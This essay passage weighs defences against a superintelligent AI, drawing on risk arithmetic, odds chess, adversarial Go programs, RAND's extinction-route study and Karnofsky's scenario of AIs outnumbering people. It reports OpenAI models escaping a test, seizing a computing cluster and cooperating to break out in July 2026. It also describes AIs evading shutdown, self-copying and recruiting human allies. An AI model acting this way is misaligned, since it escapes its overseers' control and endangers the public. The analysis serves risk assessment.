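False confidence could cancel most of the benefit of better defences. Using the same invented numbers, suppose that better defences halve the chance that an attack succeeds, from 0.5 to 0.25, which cuts the risk from 0.10 to 0.05. If governments feel so reassured that the chance of building superintelligence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk rises again to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.09. Even if building became certain, the risk would only return to 0.10. For the defences to do net harm, confidence in them would also have to make developers more careless about alignment.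 If that carelessness raised the chance of an attack from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance of building was 0.9, the risk would be about 0.11.

There is little direct evidence about how strong this effect would be. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a mathematical model with a regulator, companies that create general-purpose AI, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make AI less safe than no rules at all, while suitable standards for both groups make it safer. The model concerns ordinary regulation and doesn't predict how real governments would react to better air filters. But it is a reason not to accept a weak safeguard late in the process as a substitute for one at the start.

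### Buying time

Many people who support defences think these could delay a superintelligence, or stop weaker systems before they become stronger, but don't expect them to stop a superintelligence. In an online debate, *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, a computer scientist asked how much safer people would be if engineers removed nearly all the flaws from important software.

One participant, who had worked in computer security for about 25 years, explained that "defence in depth" in that field can mean either a series of barriers that each slow the attacker down, or several that are each supposed to stop the attacker completely, in case one has a flaw. Slowing the attacker works only if defenders can react in the meantime. A barrier that would delay a skilled human for 100 days would delay an equally skilled AI that works 100 times faster for one day. And an AI that is extremely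 good at finding flaws may find one in every barrier that was meant to stop it.

Another participant thought that cybersecurity helps only by gaining time for something else, and described two cases. In the first, the leading developer stops just short of a dangerous system to work on its alignment, but someone steals the code and runs it. In the second, a prototype that is still less capable than people breaks out of a test. If it hadn't escaped, its makers would have discovered that it was misaligned and stopped. Security helps in both cases by keeping the AI with people who are willing to stop.

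The second case is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test and seized a computing cluster in July 2026. The theft of computing power is especially worrying because an AI that people could otherwise manage might use it to become unmanageable.

A sceptic in the debate doubted that better security would stop many dangerous AIs. The sceptic argued that a godlike AI would win anyway, and that one that couldn't break into well-defended systems without human help probably wouldn't be lethal. Whether this is right depends largely on takeoff speed. A ten-year takeoff would produce many dangerous systems that good defences could stop, while a one-month takeoff would produce hardly any.

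People have had a similar debate about restricting biology laboratories to make it harder for an AI to get dangerous work done. One participant agreed that such restrictions would be of little use against a true superintelligence, but thought they might provide crucial time. Much of this defensive work would also protect people against human attackers, so it could be worth paying for even if the delay were short.

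The delay is valuable only if people use it well. Developers could spend it testing a suspicious system and improving alignment. Governments could negotiate and build the verification technology they lack, and engineers could replace old software and fit air filters. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Extra time narrows the gap only if control improves faster than AI does, so a year that companies spend making AI more capable could leave everyone worse off.

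Defence and prevention depend on each other most during a pause in AI development. Buterin wants the option of a pause so that people have time to build defences, but the pause itself would achieve little without defences that stop people from stealing the most advanced models and continuing to develop them.

### Why the early layers may matter most

Even if several layers are useful, some may be more useful than others. A common reply to worries about extinction is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument formally, with five "checkpoints" at which people could intervene. They could decide not to build a superintelligence. If they did build one, they could keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of a fully automated economy, keep it away from weapons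 of mass destruction, or switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues find the last four unconvincing. A superintelligence would be far better than people at persuasion, planning and hacking, so it could probably get resources and access without permission. It could also expect attempts to switch it off and prepare for them, for example by copying itself or by becoming so embedded in power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause chaos.

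They think the first checkpoint, preventing development, is more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and to cooperate in not building it. AI models have shown abilities that their own developers did not expect. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading developer joined, although stopping then would have meant giving up much less than stopping later.

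The case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on an assumption about how capable a superintelligence would be. It also places those checkpoints after superintelligence, but some could come earlier. Governments could keep AI out of the command of weapons now, and could decide how far to automate the economy while AI is still weak enough to control.

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the steps from an AI system to a disaster for six kinds of risk and marks where people could intervene. "Upstream" measures change how developers build AI or what it can do, while "downstream" measures take effect closer to the harm. The best place to intervene varies considerably among the four risks most relevant here.

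| Risk | Upstream measures | Downstream measures |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack by people using AI | Limit what AI design tools can do | Make a pandemic less likely or less severe |
| Cyberattack | Limit what models can do | Strengthen defences and limit the damage |
| Sudden takeover by a superintelligence | Halt development before AI reaches dangerous levels | Few |
| Gradual loss of control | Difficult, because people want capable AI | Manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met |

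Chin puts the measures against a sudden takeover almost entirely upstream. This gives prevention only limited support, because the analysis follows a single fictional scenario for that risk and doesn't estimate how well any measure would work. Chin also notes that people who discuss sudden takeover tend not to work out concrete scenarios, because they concentrate on preventing superintelligence or aligning it. The shortage of downstream measures may partly reflect how little people have looked for them.

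Chin concludes that working upstream is necessary but not enough. For example, a ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop people from gradually losing control by handing over their decisions to weaker AI systems.

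## What contests against stronger players show

Defences against a superintelligence that has already attacked are worth building only if a weaker side can sometimes hold out against a much stronger one. The claim that people would lose without being able to say how comes from chess, and chess players have measured how results change when the stronger side starts with fewer pieces. Computer scientists have also built very weak Go programs that beat very strong ones. These results are about board games, but they are some of the few quantitative results in this debate.

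### What a rating gap predicts

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. It rises when a player does better than expected and falls when they do worse. Anyone can use two players' ratings to calculate the score that each should expect, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

The rating difference is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points below their opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09, and one rated 800 points below has an expected score of about 0.01.

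Magnus Carlsen, the best human player of recent years, has been rated 2853, and by one estimate Stockfish 14 is rated 3549. The difference is 696, and 10^(696/400) is about 55, so Carlsen's expected score is about 1/56 per game, or just under two points in 100 games, probably from a few draws. An amateur rated 1100 would expect less than one point in a million games.

These figures are less exact than they look, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. People get their ratings mostly by playing people, programs get theirs mostly by playing programs, and very few games connect the two pools. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would leave the predictions for games between programs unchanged, but it would lower Carlsen's expected score from 0.018 to 0.003.

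Even human ratings differ from one pool to another. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), a report from an open-source chess project, rates the same set of games by its program at 2582 on the international federation's scale for fast chess, 2860 on the website Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. Treating the lowest and highest figures as ratings on the same scale would make an even match look like one in which the weaker side expects to score 0.07 points per game. So the formula supports the prediction that Stockfish would beat Carlsen very heavily, but the exact figure of 0.018 is unreliable.

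### Taking pieces from the stronger player

Chess players have long made uneven games more interesting by using material odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. An amateur rated about 1100 tried this against Stockfish 14. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When it started without a rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row before the amateur drew one, and the amateur needed roughly 30 more games to get a first win.

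A rook is usually counted as worth only slightly less than two bishops, but it sits in the corner for much of the game. By the time the amateur could use an extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of their lead. An advantage that arrives late may be of little use. A country's factories, for example, would help against an AI only if people had time to convert them.

The amateur's experiment refutes the idea that enough skill can overcome any disadvantage. But Stockfish isn't designed to play without a queen. Chess programs normally assume that the opponent will find the best replies, and against those replies a player without a queen loses whatever they do. Their search therefore does little to favor moves that would confuse a human. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that even the top programs before 2023 couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 when the programs gave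 odds.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero then trained versions of their program for these games. Joshi changed its search to assume that the opponent sees less far ahead than Leela does. In tests at queen odds against a fixed opponent, Leela with the old search won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions per move but only 25% when it examined 20,000, because more searching made it play more like an ordinary program. With the new search, it won 58% at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000. The change raised its rating against people online by about 150 points.

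The table gives some of the results against strong humans. A time limit of 3+2 means each player has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

| Leela starts without | Opponents | Time limit | Games | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, a grandmaster | 15+10 | 18 | 83% |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | 60+30 | 8 | 44% |
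| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3+2 | 9 | 94% |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | 3+2 | 16 | 88% |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 59 | 75% |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2166 | 90+30 | 31 | 71% |
| A queen, while the opponent starts without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster | 3+1 | 34 | 41% |

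Lenderman's match, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), was an early sign of the improvement. Benjamin then agreed to eight slow games over three days. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that strong players needed the extra time to stay competitive. Benjamin won the first two games, Leela won one, and they drew the other five. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports both this result and Caruana's heavy defeat.

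Nakamura meant to play only three games, but after losing two of them he kept going in the hope of a second win and never got it. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that Nakamura lost ten in a row but still did much better than other players in the world top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman adds that Nakamura also lost a fast match at rook odds, by 9.5 to 4.5, and was surprised that the bigger handicap made so little difference.

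The Jerusalem games were a stricter test than most online play because the players sat together in a chess club, where they couldn't cheat, and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes five human wins, in which the players simplified the position until the extra rook decided the game. Leela won 18 games by keeping positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. Kaufman checked the humans' moves with Stockfish and found that nobody had won with an accuracy below 97%, and some had lost with 90 to 92%. Leela played up to 12 of these games at once and moved at the speed of fast chess.

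In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could finish ahead over 30 games when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Xiong succeeded, with 20 points to 14, after a losing record on his first day. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, although in a normal game between masters the side without the queen would resign.

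### How much advantage offsets how much skill

Humans did much better with more time. Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, drew four games and lost six against Leela at knight odds and a 3+2 time limit. In the four slower games of the same match, he won one and drew three. Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would need about 10+5 for an even match at knight odds. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at rook odds, humans play about 600 rating points better at 90+30 than at 3+2. By that estimate, a human who scores half the points at 90+30 should expect about 3% at 3+2.

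The project also estimates that, in slow games, a human rated about 2600 would be evenly matched at knight odds, and one rated about 2400 at rook odds. If the knight-odds estimate is right, a player with Carlsen's rating of 2853 should score about 81% at knight odds, compared with about 2% against a top program with all its pieces. This is an extrapolation from a few slow matches, and Leela usually took only a second or two per move. But it suggests that a one-knight advantage and plenty of time to think can turn an almost certain defeat into a probable win.

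This is somewhat encouraging for people who rely on defences. Humanity would start with nearly all the world's land, weapons, factories and power stations, which seems a bigger advantage than an extra knight in chess. A slow takeoff would also help by giving humanity more time.

The same results also show that an advantage is worth less to a player who can't use it. By one grandmaster's estimate, an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of roughly international master strength, about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. Nobody knows where governments facing a superintelligence would be on this scale, but they rarely avoid mistakes as consistently as strong chess players do.

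Handicap games can also mislead people about how large an advantage the weaker player needs. A human now needs to be close to international master strength to break even in fast games against a program trained to play without its queen. Anyone who had watched the amateur play Stockfish would have concluded that a queen was more than enough. Kaufman says that when the project began, nobody imagined such results. If testers measure how easily people can contain an AI that isn't trying hard to exploit human mistakes, they may similarly underestimate the advantage people need.

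Leela had more practice at odds chess than a superintelligence could get at taking over the world. By December 2025 its odds programs had played more than a million games, and its developers used what they learned from those games to improve it. A superintelligence could practise in simulations, or on smaller tasks such as hacking and persuasion, but it might not find out which of its assumptions about people were wrong until it was too late to correct them.

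### Weak programs that beat strong ones

Elo's formula treats strength as a single quantity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an exception. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. One won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human. The formula would rate that program about 600 points above KataGo, yet it loses to human amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

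The attacking program beats KataGo by leading it into huge mistakes that a human would avoid, though it doesn't play Go well itself. It still won 72% of games when KataGo had longer to think and examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, at least five other programs share the weakness, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

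So a system can be far better than people on average and still fail badly in situations its training didn't prepare it for. Since the flaw survived an enormous number of practice games, a superintelligence might have similar flaws that people could exploit.

But Wang and colleagues had advantages that people might not have in a real conflict. They had a copy of KataGo to practise against, they could lose to it as often as they liked, and it didn't learn from one game to the next. They also needed up to 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the same share for a leading AI system would be very expensive. These conditions fit a developer testing a model before release much better than a government fighting one that has escaped. That is a reason to look hard for blind spots early, while people still control the copies.

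Then other people tried to repair KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the known attack to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. After some further training, which took 8% of the computing power spent on the repair, the attacker won up to 92% of games again.
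- Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all but the latest of these attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games at one superhuman setting, though it did worse when the defender was allowed to think for longer.
- They built a program with a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. It had the same weakness.

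Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one. To a human, the differences are slight and all of the attacks are about equally easy to stop, but the repaired programs didn't learn a defense that works against all of them. In the second test, the defender had used about twenty times as much computing power as the new attacker and still lost four games out of five.

According to *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same research, the repairs did increase the computing power needed to find new attacks. This matches the more modest case for pathway defences, which is that closing a route makes an attacker use more resources and wait longer.

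Whether the Go results favour people depends on which side is in KataGo's position. If a superintelligence is in that position, people may be able to beat it by exploiting a flaw it hasn't detected. But the repair results are a bad sign for defenders who patch each weakness as they discover it. They are also a problem for Buterin's and Barak's plans, which rely on friendly AI systems to protect people from hostile ones. A friendly system could be generally more capable than its opponent and still lose to an obvious attack.

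### Positions that a strong program misjudges

Stockfish, too, misjudges some positions. In what chess players call a fortress, one side has many more pieces but no way through the other side's wall of pawns. A person can often see at a glance that neither side can make progress, so the game is a draw. Stockfish may rate the side with more pieces as winning until its search reaches the point where a player can claim a draw because 50 moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move. Leela does no better in such positions.

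These mistakes hardly ever save a human, who would have to get from the starting position to a fortress against Stockfish. Most people lose long before that. Stockfish's developers haven't made fortresses a priority because they are rare, and detecting them would add too much complexity for a small gain in strength. An AI could likewise be worse than people at several things and still defeat them, as long as those things rarely mattered in the conflict.

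The fortress is a more useful example of what the weaker side should aim for. The defender can't win but only needs a draw, and even a much stronger opponent can't break through if there really is no way in. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's safeguards are meant to provide similar protection using physics and mathematics. However, it is hard to know that a defense has no gaps, and an attacker in a real conflict could wait much longer than chess's 50-move rule allows.

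### Long plans in a noisy world

Unlike chess moves, which do exactly what the player intends, real-world plans go wrong for reasons no one could have foreseen. Barak and another computer scientist, Ben Edelman, made this point in 2022. They argued that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans get longer, because the future is noisy and small surprises build up. An AI might be far better than people at writing a program or designing a molecule this week, but only slightly better at planning twenty years ahead. They concluded that people with AI tools for short tasks might be able to compete with an AI that has long-term plans.

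Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each step carries a 10% chance of an unpredictable accident that ruins the plan. Even a perfect planner would succeed only about 12% of the time. A planner who also made a few mistakes might succeed 8% of the time, so perfect intelligence would add only four percentage points. In chess, which has no such accidents, the same difference in skill could decide every game.

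A clever agent can change its plan when something goes wrong, which weakens this argument. Noise also matters less when there are many separate contests. A side with a 60% chance of winning each of 101 small, independent contests will win most of them about 98% of the time. If control of the world depends on thousands of minor advantages in business, hacking and persuasion, a modest edge in short tasks could be enough to gain it.

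Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest against a single, elaborate plot that has to work the first time, and weaker against an AI that slowly gains influence and adapts.

### The Spanish conquests

Some people who worry about an AI takeover think history is a better guide than chess. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he and his allies had taken the Aztec capital. His men were far outnumbered, and although they had steel, horses and a few cannon, most fought on foot with hand weapons, as their opponents did. By analogy, an AI with somewhat better drones, hacking tools and diplomacy might defeat countries that look much stronger.

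The obvious objection is that smallpox was a major cause of the Aztecs' defeat. It reached central Mexico in 1520 and may have killed as many as half the people in some places. Armies often collapse after losing a quarter of their soldiers, and a society that loses so many leaders and farmers is in no condition to resist an invasion. Local allies were another major cause. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other states joined the final siege because they wanted to be rid of the Aztecs.

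Supporters of the comparison reply that Cortés had achieved a lot before smallpox arrived. On the way to the capital, his force won seven battles against armies 5 to 50 times larger, though most of these numbers come from the Spanish, who had reasons to exaggerate. Supporters also count the alliances as part of the lesson, since Cortés won them by negotiation and an AI could recruit people too. This is a good reply about the allies but only a partial one about smallpox, because the early victories show that he could survive but don't show that he could have conquered an empire that smallpox hadn't weakened.

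Another problem is that the comparison uses a successful example and leaves out the failures. Juan Ponce de León, for instance, tried to found a colony in Florida in 1521 and died of a wound from the fighting. One defender of the comparison guesses that there were one or two failures for every success of similar size. That would still be an impressive record for such small forces, but far worse than Stockfish's record against people.

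The conquests are also weak evidence about the effects of intelligence, because the Spanish had better weapons and more experience of distant wars but weren't cleverer than the Aztecs. A superintelligence might have to invent its advantages, but these could be much larger than the Spanish ones.

Cortés's early weakness may be more relevant. In the first months, several of the states he passed through could probably have destroyed his force if they had kept attacking for a few days. They didn't, partly because he persuaded some that he was useful and frightened others with stories of his powerful king. So people can have more than enough strength to defeat an invader and still fail to use it in time because they don't agree that he is a threat, whereas Xiong knew from the first move whom he was playing.

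### Where the comparison breaks down

Each of the main differences between chess and a conflict with a superintelligence favours one side or the other.

| In chess | In a conflict with a superintelligence | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|
| Both players know all the rules | The AI might discover facts about the world that people don't know | The AI |
| No piece can change sides, and the players can't bring in extra ones | The AI could acquire computers, money and human helpers | The AI, unless people cut it off early |
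| The players take turns | The AI could act many times while people are making one decision | The AI, except where both have to wait for factories or deliveries |
| The loser can ask for another game | People who are extinct or have lost control can't try again | The AI in a final attack, but people if an earlier attempt fails |
| Both sides start with equal forces | People start with almost everything | People |

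The fourth difference is that people won't be able to practise against a superintelligence. Xiong played many practice games against Leela's queen-odds program before winning his match, and he would probably have lost without them. People can practise against weaker systems, and the OpenAI agents' attacks in July 2026 were a damaging lesson of this kind. Such lessons help only if the next system behaves similarly.

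The last difference gives people their best chance, but it can shrink before any conflict begins. In odds chess, the players agree on a handicap that neither can change, whereas people decide every year how many computers, factories and weapons AI systems will run. If people hand over control of these because the systems seem helpful, a hostile AI may already control most of them by the time it acts.

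## Whether a list of attack routes can cover the danger

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a superintelligence could attack. People who want to block attack routes have to draw up the list themselves, and it protects them only as far as it covers the danger. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is one of the more careful public attempts to work through such a list.

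### Three possible routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer, one of the two RAND researchers who proposed safeguards based on physical limits, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all, and they set out to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. A disaster didn't count if enough people survived to continue the species.

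They examined three threats that people often think could end humanity: nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

Vermeer's team found nuclear weapons the least likely to cause extinction. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but the team concluded that even if an AI launched every one, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

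Pathogens worried the team more. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000. But the team thought a deliberate attack might come closer than that to killing everyone. The attacker's main obstacle would be reaching communities that shut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening. The researchers couldn't determine whether such an attack was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out, according to the full report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

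The third case surprised the researchers. Speeding up ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move, to the poles if necessary, but a deliberate industrial effort to overheat the planet might. The report calls such an effort a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the researchers found it unclear what an AI would contribute to it.

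The team began with a confident hypothesis, but it held up badly. Of the three routes, they dismissed one, left one open and accepted one as a possible counterexample. They also judged each route mostly by itself. The report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a population that survived one catastrophe would be much more vulnerable to the next. Both points suggest that the separate verdicts understate the danger, even from these three routes.

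### What an attacker would need

The team also worked out what an AI would need in order to cause extinction by any of the three routes:

- the goal of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

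Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI that lacked any of the four would fail. They thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

This list may be more useful to defenders than the list of routes, because some of its items should apply to attacks nobody has thought of. Whatever method an AI used to kill people, it would still need electricity and spare parts afterwards. According to the report, the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. Defenders could therefore watch for when machines become able to run power stations and chip factories by themselves, even without knowing which attack would follow.

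But the researchers derived the four requirements from three scenarios, and a fourth scenario might not need all of them. The first requirement is the most doubtful, because an AI could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of some other project, just as people have driven many species to extinction without intending to. The RAND team argues that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, which is probably true of those scenarios.

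Vermeer advises reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet most, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. All of this would be worth doing even if AI never became dangerous. He rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution. He thinks this would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI, when in fact they care a great deal.

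The advice against a shutdown doesn't follow from the analysis of the three routes, because it depends on how someone weighs the benefits of AI against a small or unknown chance of extinction, and on whether extinction is the only outcome that should count.

### Control can come first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, replied a month later with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Among other criticisms, it repeats the chess argument by objecting that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three fields.

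The other criticism is that an AI might need only to show enough strength and disable enough of the resistance to take control. People who seize power seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. The Observatory adds that an AI might meet little resistance if it could shape what people believed or pay them to do what it needed.

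If this is right, an AI could take over without meeting all four of RAND's requirements. An AI that ruled over people wouldn't need the goal of killing them or the ability to survive without human maintainers, since its subjects could maintain it. It would still need some control of physical systems and some ability to persuade or deceive. Relying on the AI's need for human workers would therefore protect against sudden extinction but hardly at all against loss of control.

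The Dutch example is weaker than it looks. The Dutch were responding to far more than 1,150 deaths, because Germany had already invaded with a much stronger army and could have bombed other cities. An AI would first have to build up comparable strength, and people might notice. But the example understates the danger in one way. The Dutch got their country back five years later because other countries had kept fighting, and after a worldwide takeover no other country would be left to do so.

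One commenter on the reply thought the Observatory had unfairly changed the question. The commenter said RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might kill everyone, and losing control of AI wouldn't make nuclear weapons more able to do that. The commenter also argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have started by naming a method RAND had missed. The Observatory's author answered that control makes extinction easier, because whoever rules a population can turn one part of it against another, as past genocides show, and an AI in permanent control could take its time.

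The commenter is right about the scope of the study. RAND answered the question it set itself, and the answer isn't wrong just because another question matters more. But Vermeer also used that answer to advise against stopping AI development, and to support that advice he needed to consider loss of control as well. The Observatory's criticism therefore weakens the advice more than the findings.

The demand for a concrete method is harder to settle. The Observatory admits that its own scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it, which it calls "inherently frustrating". Critics of RAND can always say that the real attack would be one nobody has described, and no study of described attacks could refute them. They may still be right, but they need some other reason to think such an attack exists.

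AI systems could not yet cause the loss of control that worries the Observatory, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

### Winning by numbers

AIs that won by outnumbering people would need no secret weapon. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, and he also estimated how many AIs there might be.

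The estimate starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose that in about 2036 a developer trains the first system that can do anything a person can do from a computer at home. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power needed to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If 300 million copies ran around the clock at human speed, they would work as many hours as 1.26 billion people working 40 hours a week.

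These copies could earn money, spend it on more computers to run still more copies, and look for ways to use the computers more efficiently. Karnofsky thinks the AI population could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one. He compares this to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most of us would find that alarming, even though those people would be no cleverer than we are.

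Blocking any single attack route would still leave the AIs with their numbers and money. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would remove one thing they might do with that strength, and securing the power grid would remove another. Much of the growth in their numbers and wealth would also look like ordinary business, so for most of that time there might be no attack to block. Karnofsky expects people to create most of the AIs because it would be profitable, and to give them work throughout the economy, perhaps including operating robots and weapons.

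He answers several objections. If people tried to switch off the servers, he thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some that were safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting human allies. Like Finnveden, he doubts that a balance of power among AIs would protect people if the AIs sided with one another. There would probably be warning signs, as there are before revolutions, but people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

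The number of copies is uncertain. If each one needed ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would be tens of millions at first, which is still a huge skilled workforce but not a noticeable share of humanity. The assumption that the AIs would cooperate matters more. Karnofsky asks readers to grant it for the sake of argument. If the AIs didn't all cooperate, having more of them could even help defenders, since some might report the others. Human conspiracies usually fail long before they have millions of members. But copies of one model would have much more in common than human conspirators do, and the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 worked together to do it.

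RAND researchers have also studied what governments would want during an AI attack they knew little about. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to respond to an imagined "robot insurgency". They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. None of these measures depends much on a list of attack routes, though the participants' preferences don't show that the measures would work.

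### What closing the known routes achieves

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Suppose defenders know of three attack routes, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and a fourth exists that nobody has listed. The attacker knows all four and picks the best. The defenders then close the three known routes completely.

| Chance of success by the unlisted route | Risk before closing the three | Risk afterwards |
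|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the attacker would use the unlisted route regardless, so the defenders' work makes no difference. In the bottom row, the same work cuts the risk to a sixth. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the real world to resemble the top row, while supporters of pathway defences have to believe it is closer to the bottom row.

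The defenders also gain nothing by closing only some of the known routes. If the unlisted route has a chance of 0.05 and they close two of the three known routes, the attacker uses the third, and the risk stays at 0.3. It falls to 0.05 only when they close the last one. This is a reason to be wary of a programme that deals thoroughly with one threat because it is popular or easy to fund, but leaves an equally effective route open.

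Someone who doesn't know which row is correct still has a reason to close routes. If the top and bottom rows are equally likely, the defences lower the risk from 0.4 (the average of 0.5 and 0.3) to 0.275 (the average of 0.5 and 0.05). This is a reduction of almost a third, and all of it comes from the case where the unlisted route is poor.

Pathway defences look even better if the attacker can try every route at once. Suppose it uses all four routes, their chances of success are independent, and the unlisted one has a chance of 0.5. The attack fails only if every route fails, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.17. Closing the three known routes therefore lowers the risk from about 0.83 to 0.5. If a capable attacker combines methods, as the RAND report says it might, the danger is greater, but each defence is also more valuable.

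In all these cases, people disagree mostly about the chance that an unlisted route would succeed, which nobody can measure. Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who has himself put the risk from AI at 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. RAND's study is evidence about known routes, but it is evidence about unlisted ones only if the team, or someone like them, would probably have found a better route if one existed.

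A known route that nobody can close adds to the total risk just as an unlisted one does. Karnofsky published his argument about AIs outnumbering people years ago, so that route is on the list, but defenders have no single measure that would close it. If AIs that outnumbered people would win half the time, and people kept creating them, closing three other routes would still leave the risk at 0.5.

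### When human attackers switch targets

The example assumes that an attacker who finds one route closed will use another. There is some evidence that human attackers do this. The best-known case began in January 1973, when airports introduced metal detectors after a wave of hijackings.

Airport metal detectors at first appeared to be a clear success. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) found that hijackings fell substantially from 1973. The detectors may not explain the whole decline. The authorities also caught every offender between 1973 and 1976, courts had begun to impose sentences averaging almost 30 years, and more than one hijacker in ten since late 1971 had died in the attempt. But *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), which examined several measures against hijacking, also found that people were less likely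 to attempt a hijacking once airports had metal detectors and police at the checkpoints.

Landes looked only at hijackings, but Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also looked at other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of terrorist attacks involving more than one country from 1968 to 1988. They first modelled how the number of attacks of each kind depended on the recent numbers of every kind, to find out which kinds tended to rise when others fell. Then they tested whether the level of each kind changed when governments introduced each of six policies.

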